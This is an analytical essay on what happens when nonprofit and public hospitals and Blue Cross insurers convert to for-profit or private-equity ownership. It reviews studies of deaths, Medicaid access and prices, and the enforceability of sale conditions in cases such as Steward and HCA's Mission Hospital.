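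KFF Health News' *Uncompensated Care Declines when Not-for-Profit Hospitals Convert to For-Profit* reports that an earlier study by Thorpe, Florence and Seiber found that hospitals provided less uncompensated care, or care they are not paid for, after conversion. The reduction was large at public hospitals that became for-profit, many of them small and rural. A study of 17 acquisitions in California between 1980 and 1992 found no uniform drop, according to California Healthline's *For-Profit Conversions*. Seventeen hospitals in one state are too few to outweigh the national result, but they suggest that some buyers kept treating people who could not pay.

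### Deaths in the older studies

Picone and colleagues studied Medicare records from 1984 to 1995. They found that patients admitted one or two years after a hospital became for-profit were about 9 percentage points more likely to die within a year than patients admitted five or more years before the change. Among patients admitted three or more years after the change, the difference had disappeared. Operating margins were 6 points higher by then. Employment and wages fell around the time of conversion and partly recovered later, around the time death rates came down.

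Picone and colleagues offered two explanations. New managers may have cut too many skilled staff, then eased the cuts after seeing the results. Or any change of owner may disrupt a hospital for a while. If the second were true, deaths should also rise when a for-profit hospital becomes public or nonprofit. Deaths did not rise in those cases, so the researchers favored the first.

But the estimate depends on only about 200 of the sample's 73,503 admissions, those from one or two years after conversion, and the true increase could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 17 points. The rise in deaths within 30 days or six months was too uncertain to distinguish from chance in the main analysis. When Picone and colleagues compared hospitals within the same area instead of following each hospital over time, the increase was larger and part of it persisted.

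Joynt and colleagues studied the same two years after conversion, in a sample thousands of times larger, and found no harm to patients. The conversions may also have been different. In the 1990s, consumer groups were less active and Hospital Compare, the federal program that publishes hospitals' quality scores, did not yet exist. A buyer in 2008 ran a greater risk of being caught if care got worse.

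Another possible reason is the choice of comparison hospitals. Cutler and Horwitz found that nonprofit hospitals tended to copy undesirable behavior from for-profit ones in their market. Joynt and colleagues compared converted hospitals with others in the same regions. If those neighbors were cutting back too, the comparison would understate what conversion did to patients. Copying cannot explain the whole contrast, since it would have affected the older studies too, but conversion may have affected patients even where the study found no difference.

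### Public hospitals under private operators

Governments controlled 42% less of American hospital capacity in 2019 than in 1983. Most of the decline came from privatization. Duggan and colleagues count 258 privatizations between 2000 and 2018, compared with 41 public hospitals that closed or stopped taking overnight patients. In nearly 60% of the privatizations, the government kept the buildings and hired a private organization to run them. The rest were sales, long leases or joint ventures.

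They compared these hospitals with 802 public hospitals that did not change owners and were at least 15 miles from any that did, which reduces the effect of neighboring hospitals copying one another. The two groups followed similar trends before privatization and diverged immediately afterwards. Duggan and colleagues warn that privatizations do not happen at random, but the main results held when they matched each privatized hospital with a similar public one.

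Before the change, the hospitals lost about 4% of revenue on their operations. Afterwards, average revenue per patient rose by about 6%, or $485, enough to produce a small surplus. The new operators raised prices and shifted towards patients and services that brought in more revenue. Over five years, they cut about 70 full-time jobs at the average hospital, or 13.5% of the total. The number of nurses per patient did not fall, and most of the lost jobs were in a broad group that includes technicians, managers and office staff.

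Total admissions at the privatized hospitals fell by 8.4%, but Medicaid admissions fell by nearly 15%. Medicaid usually pays less than other insurers. In California, its average payment for a hospital stay was about 60% of what private insurers paid. Some of the lost patients might have gone to other hospitals, so Duggan and colleagues also counted admissions across each local market. The privatized hospitals had about 24% of the average market's capacity. If no other hospital took their lost Medicaid patients, a 15% drop should have reduced Medicaid admissions across the market by about 3.6%. The estimated drop was 4.2%, although that figure is imprecise. Patients without Medicaid seem to have found care elsewhere.

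Medicaid admissions fell most in markets where a few hospitals dominated, by about 12%, and in markets with high poverty, by a similar amount. The privatized hospital alone could not account for drops this large, so neighboring hospitals must have reduced their Medicaid admissions too. Cutler and Horwitz saw the same kind of imitation in the 1990s.

When nonprofit operators took over public hospitals, Medicaid admissions fell by about 19%, compared with about 6% under for-profit operators. Total admissions fell by 14.6% under nonprofits and rose by 6.6% under for-profits. Duggan and colleagues put little weight on this comparison because most of the differences are imprecisely estimated and for-profit operators may have chosen hospitals with better prospects. Still, the figures do not support the idea that a nonprofit operator is enough to protect a public hospital's patients. The ban on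 paying out profits does not require nonprofits to admit patients who bring in too little money.

In a revision of their January 2023 study, which had not included deaths, Duggan and colleagues estimate that the 258 privatizations were causing about 920 additional deaths a year by the end of the period, while saving local governments $694 million a year. That is between three and four deaths and about $2.7 million per hospital each year. Death rates rose among people aged 65 and over, which suggests that care got worse. They also rose among people aged 55 to 64, particularly in low-income markets, where poor patients had lost access to hospitals.

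The savings come to about $750,000 for each additional death. Health economists often value a year of healthy life at around $100,000, so the savings would equal the value of the lives lost only if each person had lost about seven and a half healthy years. Even this comparison makes privatization look better than it was, because part of what governments saved came from higher prices that insurers and their customers paid. But some of these hospitals might have closed if nobody had taken them over. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that many unprofitable public hospitals were sold instead of closing, and that closure would also have left poor patients without their nearest hospital.

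### Private equity

Jiao reports that private equity firms owned at least 386 American hospitals in November 2023, about 30% of all for-profit ones. Buyers often promise capital, as Cerberus did when it bought the Massachusetts hospital group Caritas Christi in 2010. But these purchases can also take capital out, because the hospital usually has to repay the money the firm borrowed to buy it.

In 2024, Elizabeth Schrier and colleagues tested the promise by matching 156 hospitals that private equity firms bought between 2010 and 2019 with 1,560 others and comparing their assets, such as land, buildings and equipment. According to BenefitsPRO, assets had grown at similar rates in both groups before the purchases. In the two years afterward, they fell by 15% at the acquired hospitals and rose by 9% at the others. For a hospital with $91 million of assets, the average in the year of purchase,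 the gap is roughly $22 million. The researchers wrote that the acquisitions "appear to have depleted, rather than augmented, hospital assets" (quoted in Healthcare Brew, 2024).

Part of the decline may come from owners selling a hospital's land and buildings and renting them back. The sale raises cash without closing a ward, but the hospital then owes rent, and the cash helps patients only if the owner leaves it in the hospital. A 2024 study cited in Miller's *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity* also weakens the rescue argument. It found that private equity firms were more likely to buy financially healthier hospitals, which can carry more debt.

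Miller's article describes a 2025 study by Sneha Kannan and colleagues of emergency departments at 49 acquired hospitals and 293 matched ones. After the purchase, the acquired hospitals had seven additional deaths per 10,000 emergency visits by Medicare patients, a 13% increase from a starting rate of 52. Compared with the matched hospitals, they cut salary spending by 18% in emergency departments and 16% in intensive care, and transferred more patients elsewhere. Kannan and colleagues think the staff cuts are the likely cause of the additional deaths.

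Deaths at the comparison hospitals fell over the same period from 49 to 44 per 10,000 visits, according to HealthDay's *ER deaths increase after hospitals are purchased by private equity firms*. About five of the seven additional deaths therefore reflect an improvement that the acquired hospitals missed, and only about two reflect an actual rise. The missed improvement still matters to patients, but saying that "deaths rose" is misleading.

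A 2023 study of Medicare patients, summarized in The Hospitalist, found that harm caused in the hospital, such as falls and infections, increased by 25.4% at 51 hospitals acquired by private equity, relative to 259 others. Harvard Medical School's *What Happens When Private Equity Takes Over a Hospital* reports that some complications after procedures became more common even though the acquired hospitals were performing fewer procedures, on younger and less disadvantaged patients, which should have made complications rarer.

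Results for particular illnesses conflict. Johnson, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Heart Failure Care and Outcomes After Private Equity Acquisition of U.S. Hospitals*, compared 41 acquired hospitals with 192 others. *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions* includes results for heart attacks. A study presented at a 2026 conference covered lung disease, and The Hospitalist reported its findings on asthma. Danford (2025) describes the results of a study of patients' own ratings at 73 acquired hospitals. The table also includes Jiao's estimate for births. Each figure is the percentage-point change at acquired hospitals relative to matched ones, and chance alone could explain any result whose range includes zero.

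| Outcome after private equity purchase | Change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack patients who died within 30 days | −1.4 | −2.3 to −0.6 |
| Heart failure patients who died within 30 days | +0.7 | −0.4 to +1.8 |
| Asthma patients who returned to hospital within 30 days | +8.3 | +4.0 to +12.7 |
| Patients who rated the hospital 9 or 10 out of 10 | −2.4 | −3.9 to −0.9 |
| Hospital's share of Medicaid births in its region | −1.3 | −2.3 to −0.2 |

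Heart attack patients did better after a purchase, possibly because hospitals earn well from heart procedures and so keep investing in them. Johnson and colleagues found that heart failure patients at acquired hospitals became slightly more likely to have a cardiac catheterization, in which doctors thread a tube into the heart. These patients were also less seriously ill than before, compared with patients at other hospitals, but their survival rate did not improve. Each of these studies covers a few dozen hospitals, and many of the same hospitals probably appear in more than one study, so the bad results do not independently confirm one another. The studies also test so many outcomes that one or two may differ by chance.

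The acquired hospitals had delivered about 11% of their region's Medicaid babies, so the 1.3-point drop Jiao found is a loss of 12%. The loss was 15.8% in states where Medicaid paid least relative to private insurers and 7.2% where it paid most. It was also larger at hospitals that had been nonprofit (15%) than at those already run for profit (6%), though the sample included only 17 nonprofits. Among women who were still admitted, cesarean rates for low-risk births, length of stay and serious complications did not measurably change.

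### Agreement about money and disagreement about deaths

Conversion and privatization made hospitals more profitable in every period these studies cover. Hospitals' assets shrank under private equity, unlike under other new owners. The sources of the extra profit are less certain. Cutler and Horwitz thought that much of it came from higher public payments, but Picone and colleagues and Joynt and colleagues found no increase in Medicare's payments per stay. Private insurers are a more likely source. The share of hospital beds belonging to multi-hospital systems rose from 58% to 81% between 2000 and 2020, and Andreyeva, Gupta and colleagues, in *The Corporatization of Independent Hospitals*, found that independent hospitals obtained higher prices than similar ones after joining a system. Nonprofit systems can bargain for higher prices too, so some of the apparent effect of for-profit ownership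 may be an effect of size.

The evidence that hospitals turn away unprofitable patients is nearly as strong. Thorpe, Florence and Seiber found this for people who could not pay, Duggan and colleagues for Medicaid patients in general, and Jiao for births. Joynt and colleagues' contrary result covers only Medicare patients. A 2024 review in The Lancet Public Health, covering several countries, similarly found that privatized hospitals raised their profits mainly by cutting staff and treating fewer patients with limited insurance (Medical Xpress, 2024). None of the studies in the review found clearly positive effects on health.

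Deaths are harder to measure because the count depends on which patients a hospital admits and how long researchers follow them. Sloan's *Hospital Ownership Conversions* found no change in deaths inside hospitals that became for-profit, but more complications from pneumonia. It also cited other research showing more deaths after patients had gone home. Managers who cut staff have more reason to protect results that outsiders can easily see. A hospital can also lower its death rate by avoiding very sick patients, even while its care gets worse.

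For public hospitals, Duggan and colleagues' evidence on deaths deserves the most weight because it covers a large national sample over many years and includes effects on whole markets. It does not settle whether deaths rose at nonprofit hospitals that became for-profit. The large modern study of those hospitals found no increase, and the older one relied on about 200 admissions. For private equity, the rise in hospital-acquired harm is better established than any general rise in deaths. Death rates also leave out people the hospital no longer admits, so even a reassuring rate among admitted patients is weak evidence of how the poor patients it was founded to serve have fared.

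## Promises made to state officials in hospital and health-plan sales

Many buyers of nonprofit hospitals and health insurers made promises in contracts that state officials reviewed before the sale. These contracts make it possible to trace what a particular buyer promised and what happened when it stopped keeping its promises, which averages across hundreds of hospitals cannot show.

### The charitable-assets rule

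Law professors Horwitz, Aprill and Chan Loui explain in *Legal Complications Await If OpenAI Tries To Shake Off Control* (2024) that a charity must devote what it owns to its legal purposes. Its board may sell a hospital, but the money must stay in charity. Nobody can divide up a nonprofit hospital's value as Halifax's members did when it converted, because the hospital has no members entitled to a share.

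A nonprofit has no shareholders who could sue if the board sold too cheaply, so the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can sue on the public's behalf. If a nonprofit has large operations in a second state, that state's attorney general has authority too, which is how California was able to bargain with OpenAI, a company formed in Delaware.

Some states review these sales more closely than others. Massachusetts law requires a nonprofit hospital to give 90 days' notice before selling to anyone other than a charity, and the state's highest court must approve the sale. The attorney general considers whether the sale complies with charity law, whether the board took care and avoided conflicts of interest, whether the price is fair, and whether the sale is in the public interest. North Carolina requires 30 days' notice, which the attorney general can extend by another 30.

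An approved sale usually comes with some of these conditions. The buyer pays a fair price. Any money left after the seller's debts are paid endows a new charity, often called a conversion foundation. The buyer promises to keep certain services going for a set period, and a monitor checks that it does.

The sale price and the foundation preserve the charity's money, but only the service promises can make the buyer run the hospital as the charity did. These aims compete because a buyer pays less for a hospital that comes with obligations. Suppose the buyer must keep open a ward that loses $5 million a year for ten years. If it discounts future costs at 8% a year, it will offer about $34 million less, and the foundation will be that much smaller.

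### Caritas Christi becomes Steward

Caritas Christi, a Catholic nonprofit with six hospitals in eastern Massachusetts, had a much clearer need for capital than Prudential or Halifax. The Massachusetts *Statement of the Attorney General as to the Caritas Christi Transaction* (2010) describes a system that had limited capital spending to emergencies. Its buildings and equipment were more than 15 years old on average, against an industry median of 10.9 years. Bringing the average down to ten years would have cost more than $500 million over five years. Caritas also had heavy debts and an obligation of about $275 million for underfunded pensions. Consultants modelled five scenarios in 2009, and in four of them Caritas would break the terms of its loans within a year.

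Caritas looked for a nonprofit partner first. Two national Catholic systems, Ascension and Catholic Health Initiatives, turned it down in 2007. The talks with Ascension also showed that another nonprofit could offer little beyond a stronger credit rating to borrow on. The one local nonprofit with enough money was already the largest system in the state, and combining it with Caritas, the second largest, would probably have violated competition law. Vanguard, a for-profit chain, signed a letter of intent, but they could not agree on the pensions or on a period in which Vanguard would not resell Caritas.

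In 2010 Steward, a new company set up by the private equity firm Cerberus, bought Caritas. The price was about $495 million, which Steward covered entirely by paying off or taking over Caritas's debts, pensions and other liabilities, so no money was left for a foundation.

Some members of the public wanted the attorney general, Martha Coakley, to make Steward fund community foundations anyway. Her office refused, partly because Steward had agreed to keep up Caritas's charity care while also paying taxes. The office also reasoned that Massachusetts lets a charity sell to a for-profit buyer only if carrying on as a charity is impossible or impracticable, which would have been hard to argue if Caritas had been worth enough to endow large foundations. Where this test works as intended, the hospitals that pass it are the ones with the least money to preserve for charity, so the public depends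 almost entirely on the buyer's promises.

Coakley did improve those promises. She got Steward to protect psychiatric and detoxification beds, pay $1.5 million for monitoring, and add two conditional years to its three-year commitment to keep the hospitals open. She also obtained the right to enforce the main terms in court, since Caritas would be winding itself up and might lack the means to enforce them. The Massachusetts Nurses Association, a union with more than 1,800 members at four of the hospitals, applauded the safeguards.

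Her office turned down requests to lengthen the commitments further, to five to ten years for keeping the hospitals open and seven for the ban on resale. It replied that Steward would want something in return for a longer commitment, and that the Caritas board had negotiated three years and could not get even that from anyone else. It also said that nonprofit hospitals had closed too, so it had no basis for a stricter rule on a for-profit one. This last argument is weak because nonprofits, though they may close for lack of money, cannot first pay owners out of the hospital's property.

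The time limits on the promises ran from the date the sale took effect, which the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office gives as 6 November 2010. Steward filed for bankruptcy in May 2024.

| Steward's promise | Length | Position in May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all six hospitals open | 3 years | Lapsed November 2013 |
| Not sell the company or a hospital, go public, or borrow to pay investors | 3 years | Lapsed November 2013 |
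| Spend or commit $400 million on capital projects | 4 years | Period ended November 2014 |
| Close a hospital only after two years of losses, an 18-month review and six months' notice | Years 4 and 5 | Lapsed November 2015 |
| Take part in state monitoring | 5 years | Lapsed November 2015 |
| Keep up charity care and community programs | No end date given | Still binding, but only useful at a hospital that was open |
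| Cooperate with the attorney general's inquiries as a charity would | No end date given | Still binding |

### Monitoring, rent and bankruptcy

In January 2013 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office published its first monitoring reports and said one year of results was too little to judge Steward. By the time it had five years of results, the main promises had expired. Attorney General Maura Healey issued the final *Reports on Steward Health Care System* (2015) on 30 December 2015, almost eight weeks after the fifth anniversary of the sale. According to Brookings' *Steward Timeline* (2026), the office found that Steward had complied overall, and that the central company had made "substantial losses" although the individual hospitals were doing better.

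A company that is losing money may well sell its hospitals if it is free to. In 2016 Steward raised about $1.25 billion from Medical Properties Trust, which owns hospital buildings, in a deal that made Steward a tenant in hospitals it had owned. Part of the money went to Steward's investors. The ban on selling a hospital's assets, which ended in November 2013, would probably have prevented such a deal.

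In the Eagle-Tribune's *Could have predicted Steward downfall started with former AG* (2024), Lori Trahan, a member of Congress from Massachusetts, described the effect of such rents at another Steward hospital, in San Antonio. Medical Properties Trust bought the land and buildings and charged $5 million a year in rent. Six years later Steward announced it was closing the hospital and blamed low Medicaid payments. By then it owed its landlord more than $30 million, about six years' rent.

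Steward also became harder to monitor. *Steward Health Care withholds financial information amid growth*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the company blacked out much of its filings to a state agency for 2014 and 2015, sent nothing for 2016, and left $246,000 in fines unpaid. Steward had promised, with no end date, to cooperate with the attorney general as if it were a charity. That promise was still in force, and Attorney General Healey's office was trying to help obtain the figures, but the agency did not get them quickly.

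After its bankruptcy, Steward closed Carney Hospital in Boston in August 2024. Norwood Hospital had been shut since a flood in 2020. Nonprofit systems took over the other four former Caritas hospitals.

The 2010 sale bought the hospitals time, but its conditions left a gap in their protection under an investor, and that gap was visible at the time. Caritas had been on course to run out of cash in about three years, and the attorney general thought at least one hospital would close without the sale. All six stayed open for more than nine years. However, Coakley's office noted in 2010 that Cerberus had no direct legal obligation to support Steward, and the companies that guaranteed Steward's promises in the draft enforcement agreement were Steward's own affiliates, which would run out of money if the group did.

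### The Quincy hospital

Steward broke one promise before it expired. In 2011 it bought Quincy Medical Center, south of Boston, for $35 million in net cash, nearly five times what the only other bidder offered. It committed to keeping the hospital open for five years, and to closing it in the next five only if things went badly, according to CommonWealth Beacon's *Steward rules*. It also had to give 18 months' notice of a closure. In 2014 it announced that it would shut the hospital by the end of the year, giving fewer than 60 days' notice, Becker's Hospital Review's *Steward's closure of Quincy Medical Center may violate agreement* reports. The state waived its own 90-day notice rule, reasoning that a faster closure was safer when the hospital had so few patients.

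The contract contained no penalty for closing early. The board of trustees that negotiated it no longer existed, so enforcement had passed to the attorney general. "They made a lot of commitments and they're walking from their commitments," said Thomas Koch, the mayor of Quincy. Paul Levy, a former chief executive of a Boston hospital, argued in a 2014 blog post, *Enforcing AG agreements with hospital*, that the closure was part of a pattern in which the attorney general could not enforce the agreements she had negotiated.

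A court might have ordered Steward to keep a hospital open, but an order cannot bring back patients who have gone elsewhere. A fixed payment for closing one would have been easier to enforce. The Caritas contract had no such payment, though it did set one for a different promise. If the Catholic rules on medical care became too burdensome, Steward could drop them by paying $25 million to a charity chosen by the archdiocese. The parties set the amount high enough that Steward would not drop the rules for convenience, and low enough not to endanger the hospitals.

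### Mission Hospital and HCA

Mission Health, a nonprofit system based in Asheville, North Carolina, sold itself to HCA, the largest American for-profit hospital chain, in 2019. HCA paid $1.5 billion, according to the public radio station WFDD (2026), and the proceeds went to a new foundation, the Dogwood Health Trust. Under the Massachusetts test, a price large enough to endow such a foundation might have blocked the sale. North Carolina's law gave the attorney general, Josh Stein, only a limited review. His office concluded that HCA was paying a fair market price, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Josh Stein Sues HCA* (2023).

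The promises in the Mission sale lasted longer than those in the Steward sale. HCA agreed that for ten years it would not sell or close the main facilities or "discontinue the provision of" listed services, including emergency, trauma and cancer care. The contract made exceptions for events outside HCA's control and for cases where a local advisory board consented. It also provided for an independent monitor.

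The North Carolina Business Court's *Order and Opinion on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment and Motion to Exclude* (2026) quotes emails from the negotiation of the service clause. Mission's chief executive, Ronald Paulus, told HCA in August 2018 that his board cared about two things, the size of the foundation and keeping the hospital's existing services for at least ten years. He wanted the list of services to be a general description, but HCA wanted a literal list. Paulus gave in, and wrote that "if we don't trust one another, we shouldn't do the deal."

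Before the state approved the sale, a lawyer in Stein's office emailed colleagues that the board thought HCA had agreed to maintain services at current levels, and added, "That's not what the APA says," meaning the purchase agreement. Stein's office obtained several changes to the agreement but left the clause on services alone. HCA now uses her email in its defense, arguing that the state knew what the clause meant when it let the sale go ahead. The judge left that argument for trial.

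Dogwood holds the right to enforce the service promises. If Dogwood does not act within 40 days of a warning from the attorney general, the attorney general can sue on its behalf, as Stein did on 14 December 2023. Mission Health could not sue because it had changed its name and begun to wind down after the sale, much like the trustees at Quincy. A grant-making foundation may be reluctant to spend its money suing the region's main hospital, so the attorney general's backup right probably mattered more than it appeared to in the contract. The court treated that right as coming from the contract, separate from the state's power to review the sale, so an attorney general who leaves it out of the contract may have little to enforce later.

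The lawsuit concerns conduct in 2023. Stein alleged that HCA had let emergency and cancer care decline so far that it had in effect discontinued them. Doctors employed by the hospital saw 128 new cancer patients in December 2022 and 10 in December 2023, after an outside group of cancer doctors and the hospital's own specialist had left. Nurses testified that intensive care nurses often looked after three patients each, although the trauma standards allow at most two. The hospital's chief nurse said this happened less than four times a month. Federal inspectors found that conditions in the emergency department put patients in "immediate jeopardy". Inspectors have made this finding, their most serious, four times in five years at Mission, most recently in January 2026, according to the attorney general's office, as quoted in Carolina Journal's *Retiring judge allows Jackson's Asheville hospital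 lawsuit to proceed*.

HCA denies breaking the contract, and a spokesperson told WFDD that the hospital was confident it had complied. HCA argues that the contract only forbids ending a service altogether. Stein's successor, Jeff Jackson, has continued the case and argues that HCA must provide the listed services at or above their 2019 level.

On 27 July 2026 Judge Julianna Earp found both readings reasonable and sent the question to trial. On two smaller points, she ruled that HCA cannot satisfy the contract by supplying rooms and equipment and leaving independent doctors to decide whether to treat anyone, and she ruled against the state's claim about ear, nose and throat surgery because the state had identified no evidence for it. McDowell News' *Judge clears path to trial against HCA* reported that no trial date had been set. The ten years end in early 2029, so much of that period may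 pass before the parties know what the promise requires.

To settle a separate antitrust lawsuit, HCA and Mission agreed to keep one of the smaller hospitals, Transylvania Regional, open until at least 2032, three years longer than originally promised, and to put $1 million into a charity care fund, Healthcare Dive reported. It is much easier to check whether a hospital is open than whether its cancer service is "generally consistent" with an earlier one.

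Rhode Island hired a monitor in 2014 to check the promises that Prospect Medical Holdings had made when it bought several hospitals there. The monitor eventually concluded that Prospect had met its capital commitments, according to the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office. Prospect filed for bankruptcy in January 2025. A monitor can check how much a buyer has spent, as in Rhode Island, or confirm that it has met its terms, as in Massachusetts, but neither check shows whether the buyer will still be solvent when the terms run out.

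### Blue Cross of California

Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans began as nonprofit health insurers. Officials expected them, in exchange for tax exemptions, to cover people whom other insurers would not take. Several converted to for-profit companies in the 1990s, and more money was at stake than in any hospital sale described here.

Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold some of the shares in 1993. At first it claimed that it did not have to give its value to charity, since the nonprofit parent still existed. Consumer groups and state officials objected, and after several years of pressure it agreed to pay about $3.2 billion to endow two health foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. Without that pressure, the charitable-assets rule would have preserved far less for charity, because the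 company's structure seemed to avoid a sale.

According to Horwitz and colleagues, critics later pointed out that investors in such conversions made even larger gains soon afterwards. Those gains suggest, but do not prove, that the foundations received too little. Share prices rose across the market in the late 1990s, and the new owners may have made the companies more valuable by running them differently. Control is also hard to price. Investment bankers typically value it at 20% to 40% of a company, so for a $3 billion company, the charity's compensation for giving up control alone could be $600 million higher at the top of that range than at the bottom.

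### Premiums after Blue Cross conversions

If new owners gain by charging more, part of what a foundation receives comes from the people it is meant to help. Dafny (2019), in *Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?*, tested for such price increases using Blue Cross and Blue Shield conversions in 11 states and 28 local markets. An earlier version, written with Subramaniam Ramanarayanan, used data on employers' health plans from 1997 to 2009. Before the conversions, prices had followed similar trends in these markets and in markets where a Blue plan had tried and failed to convert.

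Premiums rose by about 13% where the converting plan had held more than 20% of the market and barely changed where it had held less, according to figures quoted in The Incidental Economist's *For vs not for profit insurers*. These are the premiums employers pay an insurer to bear the full cost of claims. A 13% rise would have added about $780 to an annual premium of $6,000 per worker. Dafny reported in the working paper that the average effect of conversion across all markets was not statistically significant.

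Rival insurers raised their prices by about as much as the converted plans did. Dafny and Ramanarayanan took this as evidence against the explanation that customers were paying for better service, because the rivals had not reorganized and had no obvious reason to improve at the same time. It seems more likely that a dominant nonprofit had been holding prices down for everyone and then stopped doing so.

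The published paper also found that rivals' medical spending rose after a conversion. Dafny concluded that for-profit plans were probably more likely to avoid people in poor health, which was legal at the time, and that those people then went to competitors. PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public insurance, quotes this conclusion on its page *What happens when not-for-profit insurers convert to for-profit?*

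Lieber (2017), however, found in *Does Health Insurance Coverage Fall when Nonprofit Insurers Become For-Profits?* that five years after a conversion people were 1.4 percentage points more likely to have insurance, which reduced the number of uninsured by 9%. This may be partly because more people joined Medicaid, as Dafny observed in markets where the converting plan was large. But Lieber also found more risk selection, and thought that the people in the worst health, whom the Blue plans were meant to cover, might have ended up worse off.

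A foundation's grants can be compared with these costs. If it holds $3.2 billion and spends 5% a year, it gives away $160 million. A 13% premium increase takes about the same amount from customers who together paid $1.2 billion, and their rivals' customers pay more as well. California's conversion came too early for the data Dafny used, so this calculation only indicates the scale. It suggests that the public can end up no better off even when all the money is preserved for charity, if the organization that changed hands was large enough to set prices.

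### Maryland says no

Maryland rejected the sale of its nonprofit Blue Cross plan, CareFirst, which had wanted a for-profit buyer for some time. The Abell Foundation's *Blue Cross Conversion*, a study written before the company applied, warned that CareFirst's disappearance would have significant effects on the state's health care market. CareFirst declined to cooperate with the study.

CareFirst agreed to convert to a for-profit company and sell itself for about $1.37 billion to WellPoint, which had grown out of Blue Cross of California. In March 2003 Maryland's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, rejected the plan. He objected to the price, the board's handling of the sale, and the large payments executives stood to receive. CareFirst remained a nonprofit.

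By refusing the sale, the state gave up the foundation that the proceeds would have paid for, and CareFirst went without the capital a buyer might have supplied. But the state kept its largest health insurer under a board that still had to follow a nonprofit purpose, and did not have to write that purpose into a contract with a new owner. On Dafny's estimates, this was the kind of plan whose conversion would have raised premiums most. Refusal is a realistic option only when the organization can carry on without the money. Coakley could have refused Cerberus in 2010, but by her own consultants' figures Caritas would still have had to sell or close something.

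## Organizations that raised outside money and kept control

CareFirst stayed a nonprofit by going without a buyer's capital. Other mission-first organizations have taken investors' money and kept control. Crédit Agricole sells shares in a company that its cooperative banks control. Nationwide sells shares that carry almost no votes, and the foundation behind the drugmaker Novo Nordisk holds shares with ten times the votes of those the public can buy. Ben & Jerry's, the American ice cream company, had weaker protection. When Unilever bought the whole company, a contract gave a board with no shares the right to overrule Unilever on some matters.

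### Crédit Agricole

Crédit Agricole is a French banking group in which cooperatives own most of a listed company. It has 12.1 million members, who hold shares in 2,383 local banks, according to its *Group profile*. The 39 regional banks above them hold their shares in the listed company, Crédit Agricole S.A., through a holding company. At the end of 2025 the regional banks held 63.49% of it and employees and pensioners held 6.55%, according to Crédit Agricole. Other investors held the remaining 30%.

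An Italian popolare sold shares in the cooperative itself, so the rule of one member, one vote applied to every investor. Crédit Agricole's outside investors instead buy shares in its listed company, where a larger stake brings more votes, and they get no say in the regional banks. This let the group raise money on the stock market without changing its members' voting rule. In 2021 it bought Credito Valtellinese, one of the banks that the Italian decree had forced to convert.

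If each share carries one vote, the regional banks can decide alone whatever needs a simple majority, such as electing directors or approving the dividend. French company law requires two thirds of the votes cast to change the statutes or issue new shares, and the regional banks fall just short of that. Outside investors would still need the employees' help to block such a change. If every outside investor voted against it and the employees abstained, the outsiders would have 32% of the votes cast, slightly less than the third they need.

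Eric Vial chairs both the holding company and the listed company's board, according to Crédit Agricole's *Fourth quarter 2025 and full year 2025* (2026). Crédit Agricole says he has also chaired a regional bank in Savoie since 2018. Outside investors would struggle to win an argument about whether the listed company should put the regional banks first. Their influence comes mainly from the price they will pay for shares. Investors had long criticized the group's complex ownership, and GlobalCapital's *Credit Agricole untangles complex structure* reported an €18 billion deal intended to simplify it and strengthen the group's capital.

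Keeping the regional banks' majority limits how much the listed company can raise from outsiders. If the regional banks bought none of the new shares, the company could increase its share count by about 27% before their stake fell to half. The group has had little need to issue that many, since it earned €8.75 billion in 2025 and its revenue grew by 3.9%. The majority stake establishes that the regional banks kept control, but not whether their 12.1 million members control them or whether borrowers get better terms than they would elsewhere.

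### Nationwide's deferred shares

A building society cannot sell ordinary shares and remain a building society. In 2012 Nationwide's members voted to let it issue core capital deferred shares. These count as top-quality capital because the society never has to repay them and can skip the payments on them. Nationwide's *Core Capital Deferred Shares (CCDS)* explains that the board decides how much to pay, up to a cap that rises with consumer prices. For the year to March 2025 the cap was £20.87 a share, and Nationwide paid £10.25, as it had every year since 2014–15.

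Voting rights are even more limited. A member has one vote, however many deferred shares they hold. A single nominee is the registered holder for all the investors who trade the shares through the usual clearing systems, so together those investors have one vote among millions of members. The nominee told Nationwide that it did not intend to use that vote. Investors also have little to gain from breaking up the society, because if it closed down they could receive at most £126.39 a share, however large its reserves were.

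Nationwide first issued core capital deferred shares in 2013, after four years of preparation. GlobalCapital's *Nationwide gives mutuals access to equity after four year process* reported demand of £1.6 billion for an offer of £500 million. In 2017 the society raised £795 million by selling another five million shares at £159 each (Nationwide, *Issue of 5,000,000 Core Capital Deferred Shares of £1 each*, 2017). It made two tiny issues in 2020, the second at £180.789 a share (Nationwide, 2020). Altogether it has raised about £1.3 billion.

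The annual yield on this capital has varied a good deal. The first investors paid about £100 a share and so received about 10% a year. Buyers in 2017 received 6.4%, and buyers in December 2020 received 5.7%. At the £130 quoted on AJ Bell's *Nationwide Building Society (NBS)* page, a new buyer would get 7.9%.

If investors hold all 10.56 million of Nationwide's deferred shares, the society pays them about £108 million a year. If it closed, its formula would give them 16.4% of any surplus, subject to the limit on each share. Owners of ordinary shares have a claim on all the profit, including the part the business keeps, so ordinary shares with a 16.4% claim would cost more than £108 million in any year when profits exceeded about £660 million. Deferred shares are therefore cheaper for members in good years and more expensive in poor ones, unless the board cuts the payment. The comparison is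 rough, because investors would probably pay more for an ordinary share that came with votes and a claim on growth.

Deferred shares suit an organization that can plan ahead. Italian supervisors worried about banks that needed a lot of money fast, and four years of preparation would not have helped those banks. The whole £1.3 billion is also only half of what the Co-operative Bank's three rescues required. Nationwide reports no new issue after 2020, although it offered £2.9 billion for Virgin Money in 2024. Coventry Building Society's rules also provide for deferred shares, but it has none in issue, according to its *Core Capital Deferred Shares*. It bought the Co-operative Bank for cash.

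### The Novo Nordisk Foundation

Denmark has many companies that belong to nonprofit foundations. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, which makes the obesity drug Wegovy, through a wholly owned investment company called Novo Holdings. Novo Holdings' *Annual Results 2025* gives its stake as 28.1% of the shares and 77.3% of the votes.

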